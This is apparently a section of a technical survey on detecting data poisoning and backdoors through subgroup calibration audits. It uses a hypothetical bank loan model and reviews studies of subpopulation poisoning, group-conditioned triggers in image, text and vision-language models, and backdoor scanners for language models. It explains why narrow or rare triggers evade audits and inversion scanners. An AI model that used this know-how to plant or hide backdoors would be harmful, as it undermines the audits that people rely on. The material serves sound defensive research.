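The auditor's inputs also affect the results. When Kim and colleagues replaced the separate image description with values from the classifier's own second-to-last layer, the corrected model's error for dark-skinned women on PPB rose from 12.5% to 17.0%. A suspicious buyer has another reason to prefer the separate description, because whoever trained the classifier also controls its internal layers.

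### Testing whether any group is badly calibrated

A learner that searches for errors will nearly always find something, so the auditor needs to know how often an acceptable model would produce an equally bad result. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, designed a test for this. It asks whether there is any group for which the true risk differs from the prediction by more than a tolerance $\delta$. To check for predictions that are too low, the auditor proceeds as follows:

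1. Set some records aside. On the rest, fit several models $\hat g_\lambda$ that predict how far the true risk exceeds the prediction plus $\delta$.
2. Sort the set-aside records from the highest predicted excess to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and keep a running total of the actual excesses, each weighted by the predicted one.
4. Take the highest point that the running total reaches for any of the models.
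5. Simulate outcomes for people whose true risk is exactly $\delta$ above the prediction, and see how often the total climbs as high.

The test statistic is

$$T=\max_{\lambda,\gamma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ \hat g_\lambda(x_i)>\gamma}\bigl(y_i-p(x_i)-\delta\bigr)\,\hat g_\lambda(x_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of set-aside records and $\gamma$ is the cut-off at which the total stops. If one of the models recognises a badly calibrated group, its members come near the top of the list. The total climbs while it passes through them and then levels off or falls. An early peak therefore points to a small group.

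Splitting the records once guarantees the false-alarm rate at any sample size. Cross-validation, which sets aside each part of the records in turn, uses the data better but guarantees the rate only as the sample grows. In simulations with a 10% target, the cross-validated test kept to that rate even with 100 records.

The new test had more power than its competitors in every simulated setting, but the badly calibrated groups in those simulations made up at least a quarter of the population, so this evidence is less useful for narrow faults.

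An experiment on hospital data comes closer to the bank's situation. Feng and colleagues trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on 250,000 patients in San Francisco to predict death within a year. They audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test's rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The running total peaked early, and further plots showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. Nobody knows real patients' true risks, so a rejection could in principle be a false alarm, but these plots support the rejection here.

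In the published version, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues audited two other models with a tolerance of five points. One predicted unplanned readmission to the same hospital, and they found that it overestimated the risk, apparently for a small group. The other rated how toxic online comments were and gave scores that were too low across much of the data.

An auditor who distrusts the model's supplier should try several kinds of learner. Random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, because the audited forest had already used most of the patterns that such a method can detect. Kernel logistic regression, which works differently, did better. Feng and colleagues prove that adding more learners reduces statistical power only slightly. In both the readmission and the toxicity model, the most useful variable for locating errors was the model's own prediction, so an auditor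 who searched only by demographic attributes would have missed much of this signal.

### Margins of error for many groups at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers two ways for a bank to find out which groups are badly calibrated. The auditor can certify groups by bounding the error in each, so that all the bounds hold together with, say, 90% probability. Or the auditor can flag groups whose error appears to exceed a tolerance, so that on average no more than 10% of the flags are false.

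The auditor computes the bounds with the bootstrap, resampling the records with replacement several hundred times. For each sample, the auditor recalculates the error in every group and records the largest change in any group, after adjusting for group size. The margin for 90% bounds is the value that this largest change exceeds in only one sample in ten. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, the bootstrap accounts for overlap between groups.

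Cherian and Candès tested the method on simulated data in which each group covered at least a tenth of the population. The method's bounds should all have held at once in 90% of trials, but they did so in 84% with 100 records, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. With 100 records, the method certified 15% of the groups whose true error was below a chosen threshold, and with 1,600 it certified 74%. These certification rates don't measure how often the method catches groups whose error is above the threshold.

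They tested the flags on income data from California, running 1,000 trials at each sample size. The share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit at every sample size from 100 to 3,200, but the trials did not measure how many groups the method missed. They also applied the method to data on 6,781 defendants whom the COMPAS program had scored for risk of reoffending. It flagged nearly every group of under-25s. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled members of these groups high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average.

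The margins widen quickly for narrow groups. In an ordinary survey, the margin of error is proportional to the inverse square root of the group's size. The bounds follow this rule only down to a minimum share of the population, $p_*$, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their experiments. The minimum is needed because estimates for tiny groups are too unstable for the bootstrap. For a group with a smaller share $\mu$, their formula multiplies the usual margin by $(p_*/\mu)^{3/2}$, so a group that makes up 0.5% of the population gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as the usual rule would give.

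To check multicalibration, the auditor must also divide each group by score. If a 0.5% group is spread evenly over ten scores, each piece has mass 0.05% and the multiplier is 89. The auditor can lower $p_*$, but the bounds then depend on less stable estimates.

### How badly calibrated are honest models?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence on the size of the errors that models without backdoors usually make. They used nine datasets and ten kinds of model, from decision trees to fine-tuned language models. For each dataset they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, age > 60", each with at least 0.5% of the data. They did more than 45,000 runs of algorithms that correct multicalibration errors, over 40,000 of them on tabular data, and compared the results with uncorrected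 models.

Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be nearly multicalibrated. The table gives results for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. With about 10,000 examples, it is the smallest of the tabular datasets. The figures are smoothed calibration errors, calculated by blending neighbouring scores instead of sorting them into bands. The last column shows the effect of isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates scores for the whole population without using the groups.

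| Model | Error overall | Error in worst group | Worst group after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.122 |

The correction algorithms did not improve the first three models by a statistically significant amount on this dataset. They helped more on image and language data. For a vision transformer used to detect cancer in tissue images, correction lowered the error in the worst group from 0.07 to 0.02.

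These figures give the bank a rough baseline. For a neural network, an error of 0.3 in one of the bank's named groups would be far outside the normal range, but an error of 0.05 would not, so an attacker could plant a small shift without making the model look unusual. For a naive Bayes model, even 0.3 might not look unusual at first. Recalibrating that model for the whole population would lower the baseline and make a planted error easier to see, but recalibration didn't help with decision trees or support vector machines.

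Some of the baseline is sampling noise. The smallest group that Hansen and colleagues allowed would have about 50 members in a dataset of 10,000, and if a fifth of them had the outcome, chance alone would move the observed rate by nearly six percentage points. The baseline also depends on the measure. The decision tree's worst-group error was 0.166 with smoothing and 0.261 with ten fixed score bands. The bank should therefore train several honest models of the same type and measure them all the same way, on records that none of them has seen. Neural networks usually fit their training data so closely that errors in small groups don't show up in it.

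The baseline also applies only to a short list of groups. Hansen and colleagues point out that a group can be constructed on which nearly any imperfect model is badly calibrated, such as the people it classifies wrongly. The more groups an auditor searches, the worse the worst result will look, even for a model without a backdoor. A bank that searches 63 million groups would have to run the same search on its backdoor-free models before it could call a result suspicious.

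### When group membership or outcomes are uncertain

So far the auditor has known who belongs to each group, but a bank may not be allowed to record its customers' race, for instance. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study audits that guess membership from other information. They write $g$ for the true group, $\hat g$ for the guessed one and $\mathrm{err}(\hat g)$ for the share of the whole population that the guess puts on the wrong side. If $\mathrm{AE}$ is the size of the multiaccuracy violation and $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the model's mean squared error, then

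$$\mathrm{AE}(g)\le \mathrm{AE}(\hat g)+\min\Bigl(\mathrm{err}(\hat g),\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}\cdot\mathrm{err}(\hat g)}\Bigr).$$

The bound holds because only misplaced people can make the two violations differ, and no prediction can be off by more than 1. It also holds for calibration error inside the group when that error is weighted by the group's size.

Bharti and colleagues tried this on about 127,000 chest X-rays, guessing each patient's race and sex from the image. Two of their models had a calibration error of about 0.03 in the worst of the guessed groups, but the bounds for the true groups were 0.11 and 0.12. Most of each bound therefore came from uncertainty about which group patients belonged to.

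For a narrow group, this uncertainty can be larger than the violation the audit is looking for. The four-answer fault in the bank's model causes a multiaccuracy violation of 0.0015. To rule out a violation of that size, the bank would need a guess at who belongs to the group that misplaces fewer than 15 people in 10,000. The group has only 50 members, so a guess that nobody belongs to it misplaces 50.

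A poor guess at who is in the group can still help detect a fault, even if it can't rule one out. Suppose the guess includes half of the group's members, and half of the people in it are not members. The average error in the guessed group is then 0.15 instead of 0.3. The bank needs about 17,400 records instead of 4,400, by the earlier formula for testing a single suspected group.

Errors in the recorded outcomes distort the audit differently. If the bank records 5% of outcomes wrongly at random, a group that really defaults at a rate of 10% will appear to default at 14%. An accurate model's predictions will then look four points too low for that group, and predictions with a planted increase of 30 points will look only 26 points too high. Deliberate changes are more dangerous. Suppose five of the 50 people in the target group defaulted and the tampered model predicts 20 defaults. Someone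 with access to the bank's records could make the model look right on average by changing 15 of the 10,000 recorded outcomes.

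## Experiments: errors planted in a natural subpopulation

Subpopulation attacks are the ones the audit is most likely to detect. The planted errors fall on people's ordinary forms, so the bank's past records contain them in proportion to the size of the target group. Researchers have planted many such errors in controlled experiments, but they measured the damage in a group they already knew. To judge whether a search would have found that group, we have to compare its size with the number of records needed to detect the errors.

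### How much damage a few false records do

Jagielski and colleagues chose target groups either by matching attributes or by clustering. In the UCI Adult census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, they matched attributes such as race, sex and education. For clustering, they sorted records into 100 clusters based on a neural network's internal representation of each record. The attacker had access to a separate sample from the same source, but not to the training data itself. The attacker copied the target group's records from that sample, gave them all the same false label and added them to the training data. The number of false records was half, equal to or twice the number of genuine records in the group.

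| Model's task | False records per genuine one | Rise in error, worst-hit cluster | Average of the five worst-hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 74 points | 62 points |
| Sex from a face (UTKFace) | 1 | 50 points | 39 points |
| Tone of a film review (IMDB) | 2 | 51 points | 30 points |
| Income (UCI Adult) | 2 | 67 points | 37 points |

The CIFAR-10 result required 126 false images alongside 25,000 genuine ones, and the UTKFace result required 29 alongside 7,000. With one false record per genuine one, average error outside the target groups rose by 0.5 to 2.9 points on these four models.

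These are the worst results from many clusters, chosen after the damage was known, so they overstate what an attacker could expect from an arbitrary target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes a similar point about attacks on single inputs, where an overall success rate hides how much the difficulty varies between targets.

The attack did less damage to groups defined by attributes. On the Adult data, Jagielski and colleagues kept only groups of 10 to 100 records. With two false records per genuine one, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of about 20 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over fell from 100% to 60%, even though the network received only pixels, not age or race.

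### Which groups are easy to harm

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) investigated what makes one group easier to attack than another. They formed 4,338 groups of low earners from the Adult data and counted how many false records it took to make a linear classifier misclassify half of each group. The number varied widely, even between similar groups. Women in clerical jobs whom the census lists as "unmarried" required about 310 false records, or 2% of the training set, while a similarly sized group of women in clerical jobs listed as "not in family" required about 1,100, or 7%.

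Neither the size of the group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted well how hard the group was to attack. A better predictor was how closely a second model could fit the clean data while getting at least half of the group wrong. If this model fits almost as well as the normal one, the group is easy to attack. The easiest groups to attack are therefore those a model can get wrong without affecting its predictions for anyone else, and an auditor who watches only the overall figures will get the least warning about them.

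Larger models seem to be more vulnerable. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 attacks on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. When the target group had two false labels for every true one, the attacks damaged the largest models 89%, 45% and 22% more than the smallest, respectively. On one group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

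Gupta and colleagues also found that the smallest annotated groups were hard to harm. These groups lost an average of only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs. If this held generally, it would help auditors, because groups too small to audit would also be hard to attack.

I doubt that it helps the bank much, though.

The results on the Adult data were different, with up to 80 points of damage in a group that made up 3% of the training set. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the attributes that define an Adult group are themselves inputs to the model, whereas a network has to infer hair colour or age from a photograph. A loan application is much more like a census record than like a photograph. The limit also applies only to attackers who tamper with labels. A company that trains the model itself can change the predictions for a group of any size.

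### Cleaning the training data

Several defences try to delete the false records before or during training. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which removes records with unusually large errors, and another defence that removes records with unusual effects on the model. They gave both the exact number of false records. On UTKFace, TRIM eliminated the 48-point damage in the worst-hit cluster, but in another cluster the damage rose from 24 points to 26. Activation clustering found every false face, but it removed 25.7% of the training set, including so much genuine data that the damage only fell from 22 points to 19.

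TRIM can even make the problem worse. When false labels outnumber true ones in a group, the model learns the false label, and TRIM then deletes the genuine records because they fit badly.

Jagielski and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. It assumes that the population consists of $k$ non-overlapping groups, that the learner is given each record's group, and that it assigns everyone in a group the same label, based only on the labels in that group. The attacker takes the smallest group in the training data and adds a copy of it with every label reversed, which requires at most $n/k$ false records for a training set of $n$ records. The training data then contains two equally plausible versions of the group, with nothing to show which is the original, so the learner has less than an even chance of keeping the label it originally gave the group.

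Real models fit these assumptions only partly. Nearest-neighbour methods decide locally in this sense, and some evidence suggests that neural networks do too, but no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with two false records per genuine one. The theorem also covers only defences that use the training data alone. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a carefully annotated validation set might expose an attack if the defender knows which groups to check. A subgroup audit uses trustworthy records as the validation set and searches for the affected group.

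### What a subgroup audit would have seen

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024), a paper that proposes an attack, lists as a weakness of subpopulation attacks that fairness measures on test data readily expose them. That is true if the test data include enough members of the targeted group.

If the planted errors all push towards the same label, the formula used earlier for the bank gives the number required, with the rise in the group's error rate replacing the shift of 0.3. For a search through 100 groups, the threshold is 3.48 standard deviations. We can estimate the group's size in the test data from its size in the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images to 25,000 training images, so the cluster attacked with 126 images should have about 50 members in the test set. The Adult estimates assume that the researchers split the data into three equal parts.

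| Target group | Rise in error | Estimated test records | Needed, one suspected group | Needed, 100 groups | Needed, 63 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 cluster | 74 points | 50 | 4 | 9 | 23 |
| IMDB cluster | 51 points | 260 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Adult cluster | 67 points | 48 | 5 | 11 | 28 |
| UTKFace cluster | 50 points | 25 | 8 | 19 | 49 |
| Adult, Black women with high-school education | 15 points | 10 to 100 | 91 | 217 | 566 |

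The normal approximation behind these figures is crude for such small numbers, but the gaps are wide. An auditor whose list included the right 100 clusters would have found all four attacked clusters. The same auditor would probably have missed the damage to Black women with a high-school education, a group that any fairness audit might include. The fall from 100% to 60% on UTKFace is even less reliable, since it could have come from as few as five test images, two of them misclassified.

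The damage is often too small to detect in the attribute groups, which are easy to list, and obvious in the clusters, which may not be on any auditor's list. Jagielski and colleagues looked at some of their face clusters. One contained mostly older white men. Another contained bearded men, men with darker skin and possibly some white men in poor light, a mix that no combination of age, race and sex describes.

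An auditor can include clusters in the group class because "closest to this centre in this network's representation" can be computed from the image. But the clusters may differ from one network to another. That may explain why the average damage in the five worst-hit clusters dropped from 62 points to 16 when Jagielski and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 targets with a different network from the one they attacked.

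Partial overlap may still be enough, as it was when the bank had to guess who belonged to a group. If the two clusters are the same size and share half their images, the 74-point error on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 37 points, and a search through 100 clusters needs 35 images, fewer than the 50 available. On UTKFace, the error shrinks to 25 points and the search needs 75 images, three times as many as are available.

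Some natural groups don't appear in the audit records. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack whose false records all come from a class the model was never meant to handle, such as an enemy vehicle labelled as a friendly one. The inputs need no trigger, but they have zero mass in the audit distribution, so calibration figures can't reveal the fault. Yang and colleagues propose a detector that examines the trained model instead.

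Language models add a different complication, because free text usually has no later outcome to compare with a prediction. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*

A 2026 paper describes how an attacker can plant stereotypes in a language model through harmless-looking training text. Scores on general tests of reasoning and coding typically moved by no more than 0.1 points. In a test about social class, the share of answers that another model judged biased rose by more than 60 percentage points, from 18.8%. A buyer would have to test for that specific stereotype to notice it.

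### When the audit labels share the corruption

All these estimates assume that the audit's labels are true. Suppose the company's training data contain 100 real market traders, 10 of whom defaulted, and an attacker adds 200 invented traders, all recorded as defaulting. The data now show 210 defaults among 300 traders, a rate of 70%. If the audit uses a random fifth of these data, about 70% of the traders in it will also be recorded as defaulting. A model that gives traders a 70% risk will pass the audit, although only 10% of real traders default.

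A model without the attacker's error would fail the same audit. Its 10% predictions would look 60 points too low, and the audit-and-correct loop would raise them to 70%, introducing the error. Using more records or a richer group class doesn't help, because the audit already correctly measures agreement with the corrupted data.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They relabelled some of the sick patients in one age or sex group as healthy in the training and validation data, but left the test labels alone. The attack made the networks miss more pneumonia in the target group while overall performance held up. The clean test labels let them measure this harm by comparing the target group with everyone, as a subgroup audit does, although they call such attacks "undetectable".

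Kulkarni and colleagues' results also show that clean labels can fail to help when the data includes few or no patients from the targeted group. They left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were so few of them. When they tested the networks on X-rays from two other collections, the fault planted in patients aged 60 to 80 showed up almost as strongly as before, but the fault planted in patients under 20 no longer showed up, because neither collection included children.

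The bank has an advantage over a hospital because a borrower's repayments don't depend on how the company labelled its training data, whereas a hospital may use the same automated tool to label both its training and its audit X-rays. But this advantage fades once the model is in use. If the planted error leads the bank to refuse market traders, later audits will contain fewer and fewer of them.

### Planted or natural?

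A badly calibrated group may not indicate a backdoor, because models without backdoors also have many such groups. In the experiments by Rose and colleagues, the clean classifier, trained without any added false records, misclassified at least half of the low earners in 1,602 of the 4,338 Adult groups.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish planted features from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set and left the labels correct. Models trained on this set tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. An untampered collection of photographs might also contain many cats in hats. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can likewise make an image classifier trained on untampered data label it "tennis ball".

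Their argument concerns triggers, but it also applies to groups of people, since being a market trader is a feature in the same sense. It applies, too, to methods that look for suspicious training records. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025) planted a subpopulation attack in a collection of bird photographs, then ran a method that finds under-represented groups by looking for hard-to-learn records. It picked out 98% of the planted records and 95% of the genuine records from the rarest group, water birds photographed on land, but only 5% of the records from the common groups. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of losses, no cut-off based on loss can reliably separate planted records from genuine records in rare groups. A defence that deleted outliers removed much of the rare group along with the planted records, and accuracy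 on the worst-served group was about 4 points lower than when the researchers protected its records from deletion.

Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more example of it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. For each experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data, and deleting the highest-scoring records removed nearly all the effect of the triggers. The assumption is less convincing for a subpopulation attack, because genuine rare groups can be strong features too. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where a few more pictures quickly improve a model's accuracy. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Warren, 2025) suggests that some assumption about how poisoned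 data affect a model may be unavoidable.

The bank can use trustworthy outcomes to find which labels are wrong, but not who made them wrong. If the company hands over its training data and the bank finds 200 market traders marked as defaulters, a forger may have invented them, or they may be real people who worked in a town whose market closed. To find out, the bank would have to check whether those 200 people exist.

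## Experiments: triggers that act only on one group

Three studies have planted group-conditioned triggers, like the loan amount ending in 37 that works only against market traders.

### Fair until the trigger appears

In *TrojFair*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) attacked image classifiers that estimate age from faces (FairFace) or diagnose skin conditions from photographs (Fitzpatrick17k and ISIC). In *BadFair*, Xue and colleagues attacked models that flag toxic comments, judge the tone of tweets or sort news by topic. Luo and Shu attacked models that answer questions about images, and tested whether the backdoor survives when the victim trains the model further.

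All three studies measure the gap in accuracy between the target group and everyone else, in percentage points. In each attack, the model is trained to react to the trigger when the input belongs to the target group and to ignore it otherwise. Without the training to ignore it, the trigger in Zheng and colleagues' experiment worked on 99% of images across all groups, and the gap was only 1.2 points. Even with that training, the trigger in the first two studies pushed between 4% and 27% of inputs from other groups into the attacker's chosen class.

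The ranges below cover different models or, for Luo and Shu, three methods of further training.

| Study and data | Target group | Gap, honest model | Gap, tampered model, clean inputs | Gap, tampered model, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, FairFace | Women | 1.0–1.1 | 1.0–1.3 | 50–59 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Fitzpatrick17k | People with dark skin | 4.8–5.0 | 4.5–6.7 | 54–58 |
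| Zheng and colleagues, ISIC | Patients under 20 | 12.9–13.1 | 12.5–13.7 | 66 |
| Xue and colleagues, toxic comments | Comments on Jewish topics | 2.0–2.7 | 2.1–3.2 | 43–46 |
| Xue and colleagues, tweets | Women | 2.1–3.2 | 2.4–4.0 | 49–56 |
| Xue and colleagues, news | Stories about Asia | 0.2–0.5 | 0.9–1.2 | 77–79 |
| Luo and Shu, skin lesions (HAM10000) | Women | – | 0.6–1.5 | 28–33 |
| Luo and Shu, chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Men | – | 1.4–5.2 | 14–15 |

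On ISIC, an auditor who tolerated a gap of up to 10 points would reject both the tampered models and the clean ones.

Luo and Shu's HAM10000 figures are for LLaVA-v1.5-7B after the victim has trained it for two further rounds. When the attacker released the model, the triggered gap was 49 points and the clean gap was about 8. On clean images, the model was right for 84% of women's images, the group the attack targets, and 76% of men's. Further training narrowed the clean gap to under 1.5 points, while the triggered gap stayed above 27. If a hospital audited the model on clean images after its own training, the model would therefore appear fairer than when the hospital downloaded it.

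The reported percentages are consistent with a final test set of 77 women and 133 men. With so few images, the gap on clean images has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be 5 points or more. The gap on triggered images has a standard error of about 6 points and is far too large to be due to chance.

Two other models gave less clear results on the same data. Qwen2.5-VL ended with a gap of 6 to 7 points on clean images and 15 to 17 on triggered ones. DeepSeek-VL ended with a gap of 10 to 11 points on clean images and about 70 on triggered ones. An auditor would need the gaps of untampered versions of these models to judge whether the gaps on clean images were suspicious.

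### What an audit on clean records can catch

None of these studies ran a multicalibration audit. Zheng and colleagues, Luo and Shu, and Xue and colleagues all compared accuracy between two groups, and Xue and colleagues added two other simple comparisons. On toxic comments, for example, the share of comments labeled positive differed between the groups by 14.3 points in the clean model and 18.5 points in the tampered one. A subpopulation attack on the same task raised this difference to 35.2 points and the accuracy gap to 76 points.

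A more thorough subgroup audit would still miss the triggered behaviour, because records without the trigger show only how the model treats clean inputs. The auditor can detect only the tampering's side effects on those inputs. In BadFair, clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and for one of the Fitzpatrick17k models the clean gap grew from 4.8 to 6.7 points. By the formula used earlier for the bank, an auditor would need about 3,100 members of a suspected group to notice a two-point drop from 80% accuracy. The whole Fitzpatrick17k collection has 16,577 images, including those used for training. Some narrower group may have larger side effects, but none of the three papers reports looking for one.

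Luo and Shu also tried to remove the backdoor by pruning the network, which left a gap of 5.7 points on triggered inputs in one test. They argue that a fairness audit would normally flag a model with a gap this large. But the gap appears only on triggered inputs, which an ordinary fairness audit doesn't include.

The attacker loses this protection if the trigger is common. *FIDA* (2026) describes backdoors in facial recognition models with triggers such as glasses, lip colour and facial hair, and warns that some people will activate the backdoors by accident. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests trigger words, one of which occurs in 23% of clean coding instructions.

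Suppose a fifth of people wear glasses and the target group makes up 5% of the population. If the two are independent, 1% of ordinary records activate the backdoor. With about 13,600 records, an auditor could find a shift of 0.3 among 63 million groups, provided that "members of this group who wear glasses" was one of them.

### Adding triggers to the audit records

The obvious way to detect rarer triggers is to insert suspected ones into the audit records and repeat the audit. In the earlier bank example, the trigger appeared on one form in a million, so a file of 27,200 records would almost certainly contain no activated inputs. If the auditor guesses the trigger correctly and adds it to every form, the share of activated inputs rises from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.005, the share of the whole target group. The file then contains about 136 activated inputs, the number needed to search 63 million groups.

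But each record still carries the outcome that belongs to the original form. Write $x'$ for the form with the trigger inserted and $p^*$, as before, for the true probability of default. The average error that the auditor measures in a group is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x')-y]=\mathbb{E}[p(x')-p^*(x')]+\mathbb{E}[p^*(x')-p^*(x)].$$

The first term on the right is the model's real error on the altered forms. The second is how much the alteration changes the true risk, and the auditor has no data on this change. The auditor can safely use the original label only when the second term is close to zero.

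It is reasonable to assume that the triggers in these experiments don't change the true outcome. A stray word doesn't make a toxic comment harmless, and a small patch in the corner of a photograph doesn't change a patient's diagnosis, so Zheng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues score triggered inputs against the original labels. Similarly, a borrower who asks for 8,037 instead of 8,000 is about as likely to repay. If the trigger were a loan ten times as large or a different occupation, we could no longer rely on the original outcome.

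The auditor can also work without labels by scoring each record with and without the candidate trigger and looking for groups whose scores change. Chance variation in outcomes doesn't affect this comparison, so a single affected person may be enough to reveal a large shift. A sample of 600 records has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

Models without backdoors also react to strange inputs, such as a picture with a tennis ball added. The auditor should therefore give these models the same altered inputs and measure how much their scores change.

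### The number of triggers to try

The auditor first has to guess the trigger, which in text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the auditor tries every possible trigger on 600 records. The last column shows how trigger length affected the attack on toxic comments in BadFair.

| Tokens in trigger | Possible triggers | Model runs | Time at a million runs a second | Triggered gap in BadFair |
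|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 30 seconds | 21 points |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹² | 17 days | – |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,400 years | 46 points |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6 trillion years | 52 points |

An auditor can easily rule out one-token triggers, which were also the weakest. By three tokens, exhaustive search is hopeless.

The number of records is a much smaller problem. If the auditor used labels and tested every three-token trigger against all 63 million groups, the Bonferroni threshold would rise from 6.15 to about 10.1 standard deviations, and the file would need about 66,000 records instead of 27,200.

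An auditor can't find a digital-signature trigger by testing a list of candidates, because they would have to forge a new signature for every record. Luo and Shu's trigger combines added text with a faint pattern spread across a whole image, and there are far too many such patterns to list.

### Shortcuts, and why they fail for narrow groups

An auditor can often set off an ordinary backdoor without the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several language models and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also work. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

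Another shortcut is trigger inversion, in which a program adjusts a candidate trigger step by step until it makes the model put a batch of clean inputs into one class. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, this gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's test rounds, but it required a lot of computation and struggled with triggers that look like ordinary data. Trigger length also affected the results in *CSO-LLM* (2026), where several inversion methods sometimes recovered a one-token trigger, but most did much worse than the best method on a three-token trigger.

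Group-conditioned triggers largely defeat inversion scanners. Xue and colleagues tested two of these scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each attack. When the backdoor was a conventional one that affects everybody, PICCOLO caught 49 of the backdoored models and DBS caught all 50. When the trigger was group-conditioned, PICCOLO caught only 6 and DBS only 9. Neither scanner flagged more than two clean models in any test.

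One reason is that the scanners look for a trigger that works on a whole batch of inputs, while this one works mainly on members of the target group. The batches contained 20 clean inputs per class. If the target group makes up 0.5% of the population, about nine in ten batches of 20 will contain no members of the group.

Both teams then tried a separate inversion for each group within each class. Zheng and colleagues' version flagged 21 of 30 tampered models but also 19 of 30 untampered ones, so it could not usefully tell them apart. Xue and colleagues' version classified 14 of 20 models correctly, but random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Both versions also require the auditor to know which attribute the attacker used, and running a separate inversion for each of 63 million groups would be impractical. An audit with inserted triggers avoids this problem because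 the auditor can score the altered records once and reuse those scores for every group.

### Behavioural searches in 2026

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes the recent method closest to such an audit. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that users download to fit a language model to a task, in this case detecting prompts that try to hijack another model. Lelle put each of 21 prefixes in front of 60 malicious test prompts and counted how many the adapter passed as harmless. Lelle treated an adapter as suspicious if one prefix got far more prompts passed than the average, or if the average itself was high.

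Lelle tested 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters. When the prefixes included the trigger or a close relative, both measures separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones perfectly. With 15 unrelated prefixes, they caught 25 and 26 of the 30, with no false alarms. But the relatives had to be close. Adapters trained with a citation of one internet standard as the trigger reacted to about 96% of prompts with citations from the same series, but only 17% of those with similar citations from other bodies. When Lelle used a trigger made of common English words, the first measure failed entirely.

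The same measures would have trouble detecting a trigger that acts only on a narrow group. A single effective prefix has to flip at least two of the 60 prompts to exceed the threshold that Lelle set for unrelated prefixes. If the target group supplies 1% of prompts, the 60 have only about a 12% chance of including at least two from that group.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't start from a list of prefixes, because backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

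1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different settings.
2. Extract the strings that recur in those texts.
3. Rank pieces of these strings by their effect on the model's attention and output, and keep the best ten.
4. Add each of the ten to simple test prompts and see whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

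The ranking and the final check both use generic prompts, so a trigger that only affects comments about one religion might appear among the leaked strings but fail both steps. The auditor could instead rank and test the strings on the audit records, then search the resulting changes by subgroup. Testing ten candidates on 600 records would take only 6,000 model runs, plus the ranking. This combination is an inference from the two methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers that work regardless of group.

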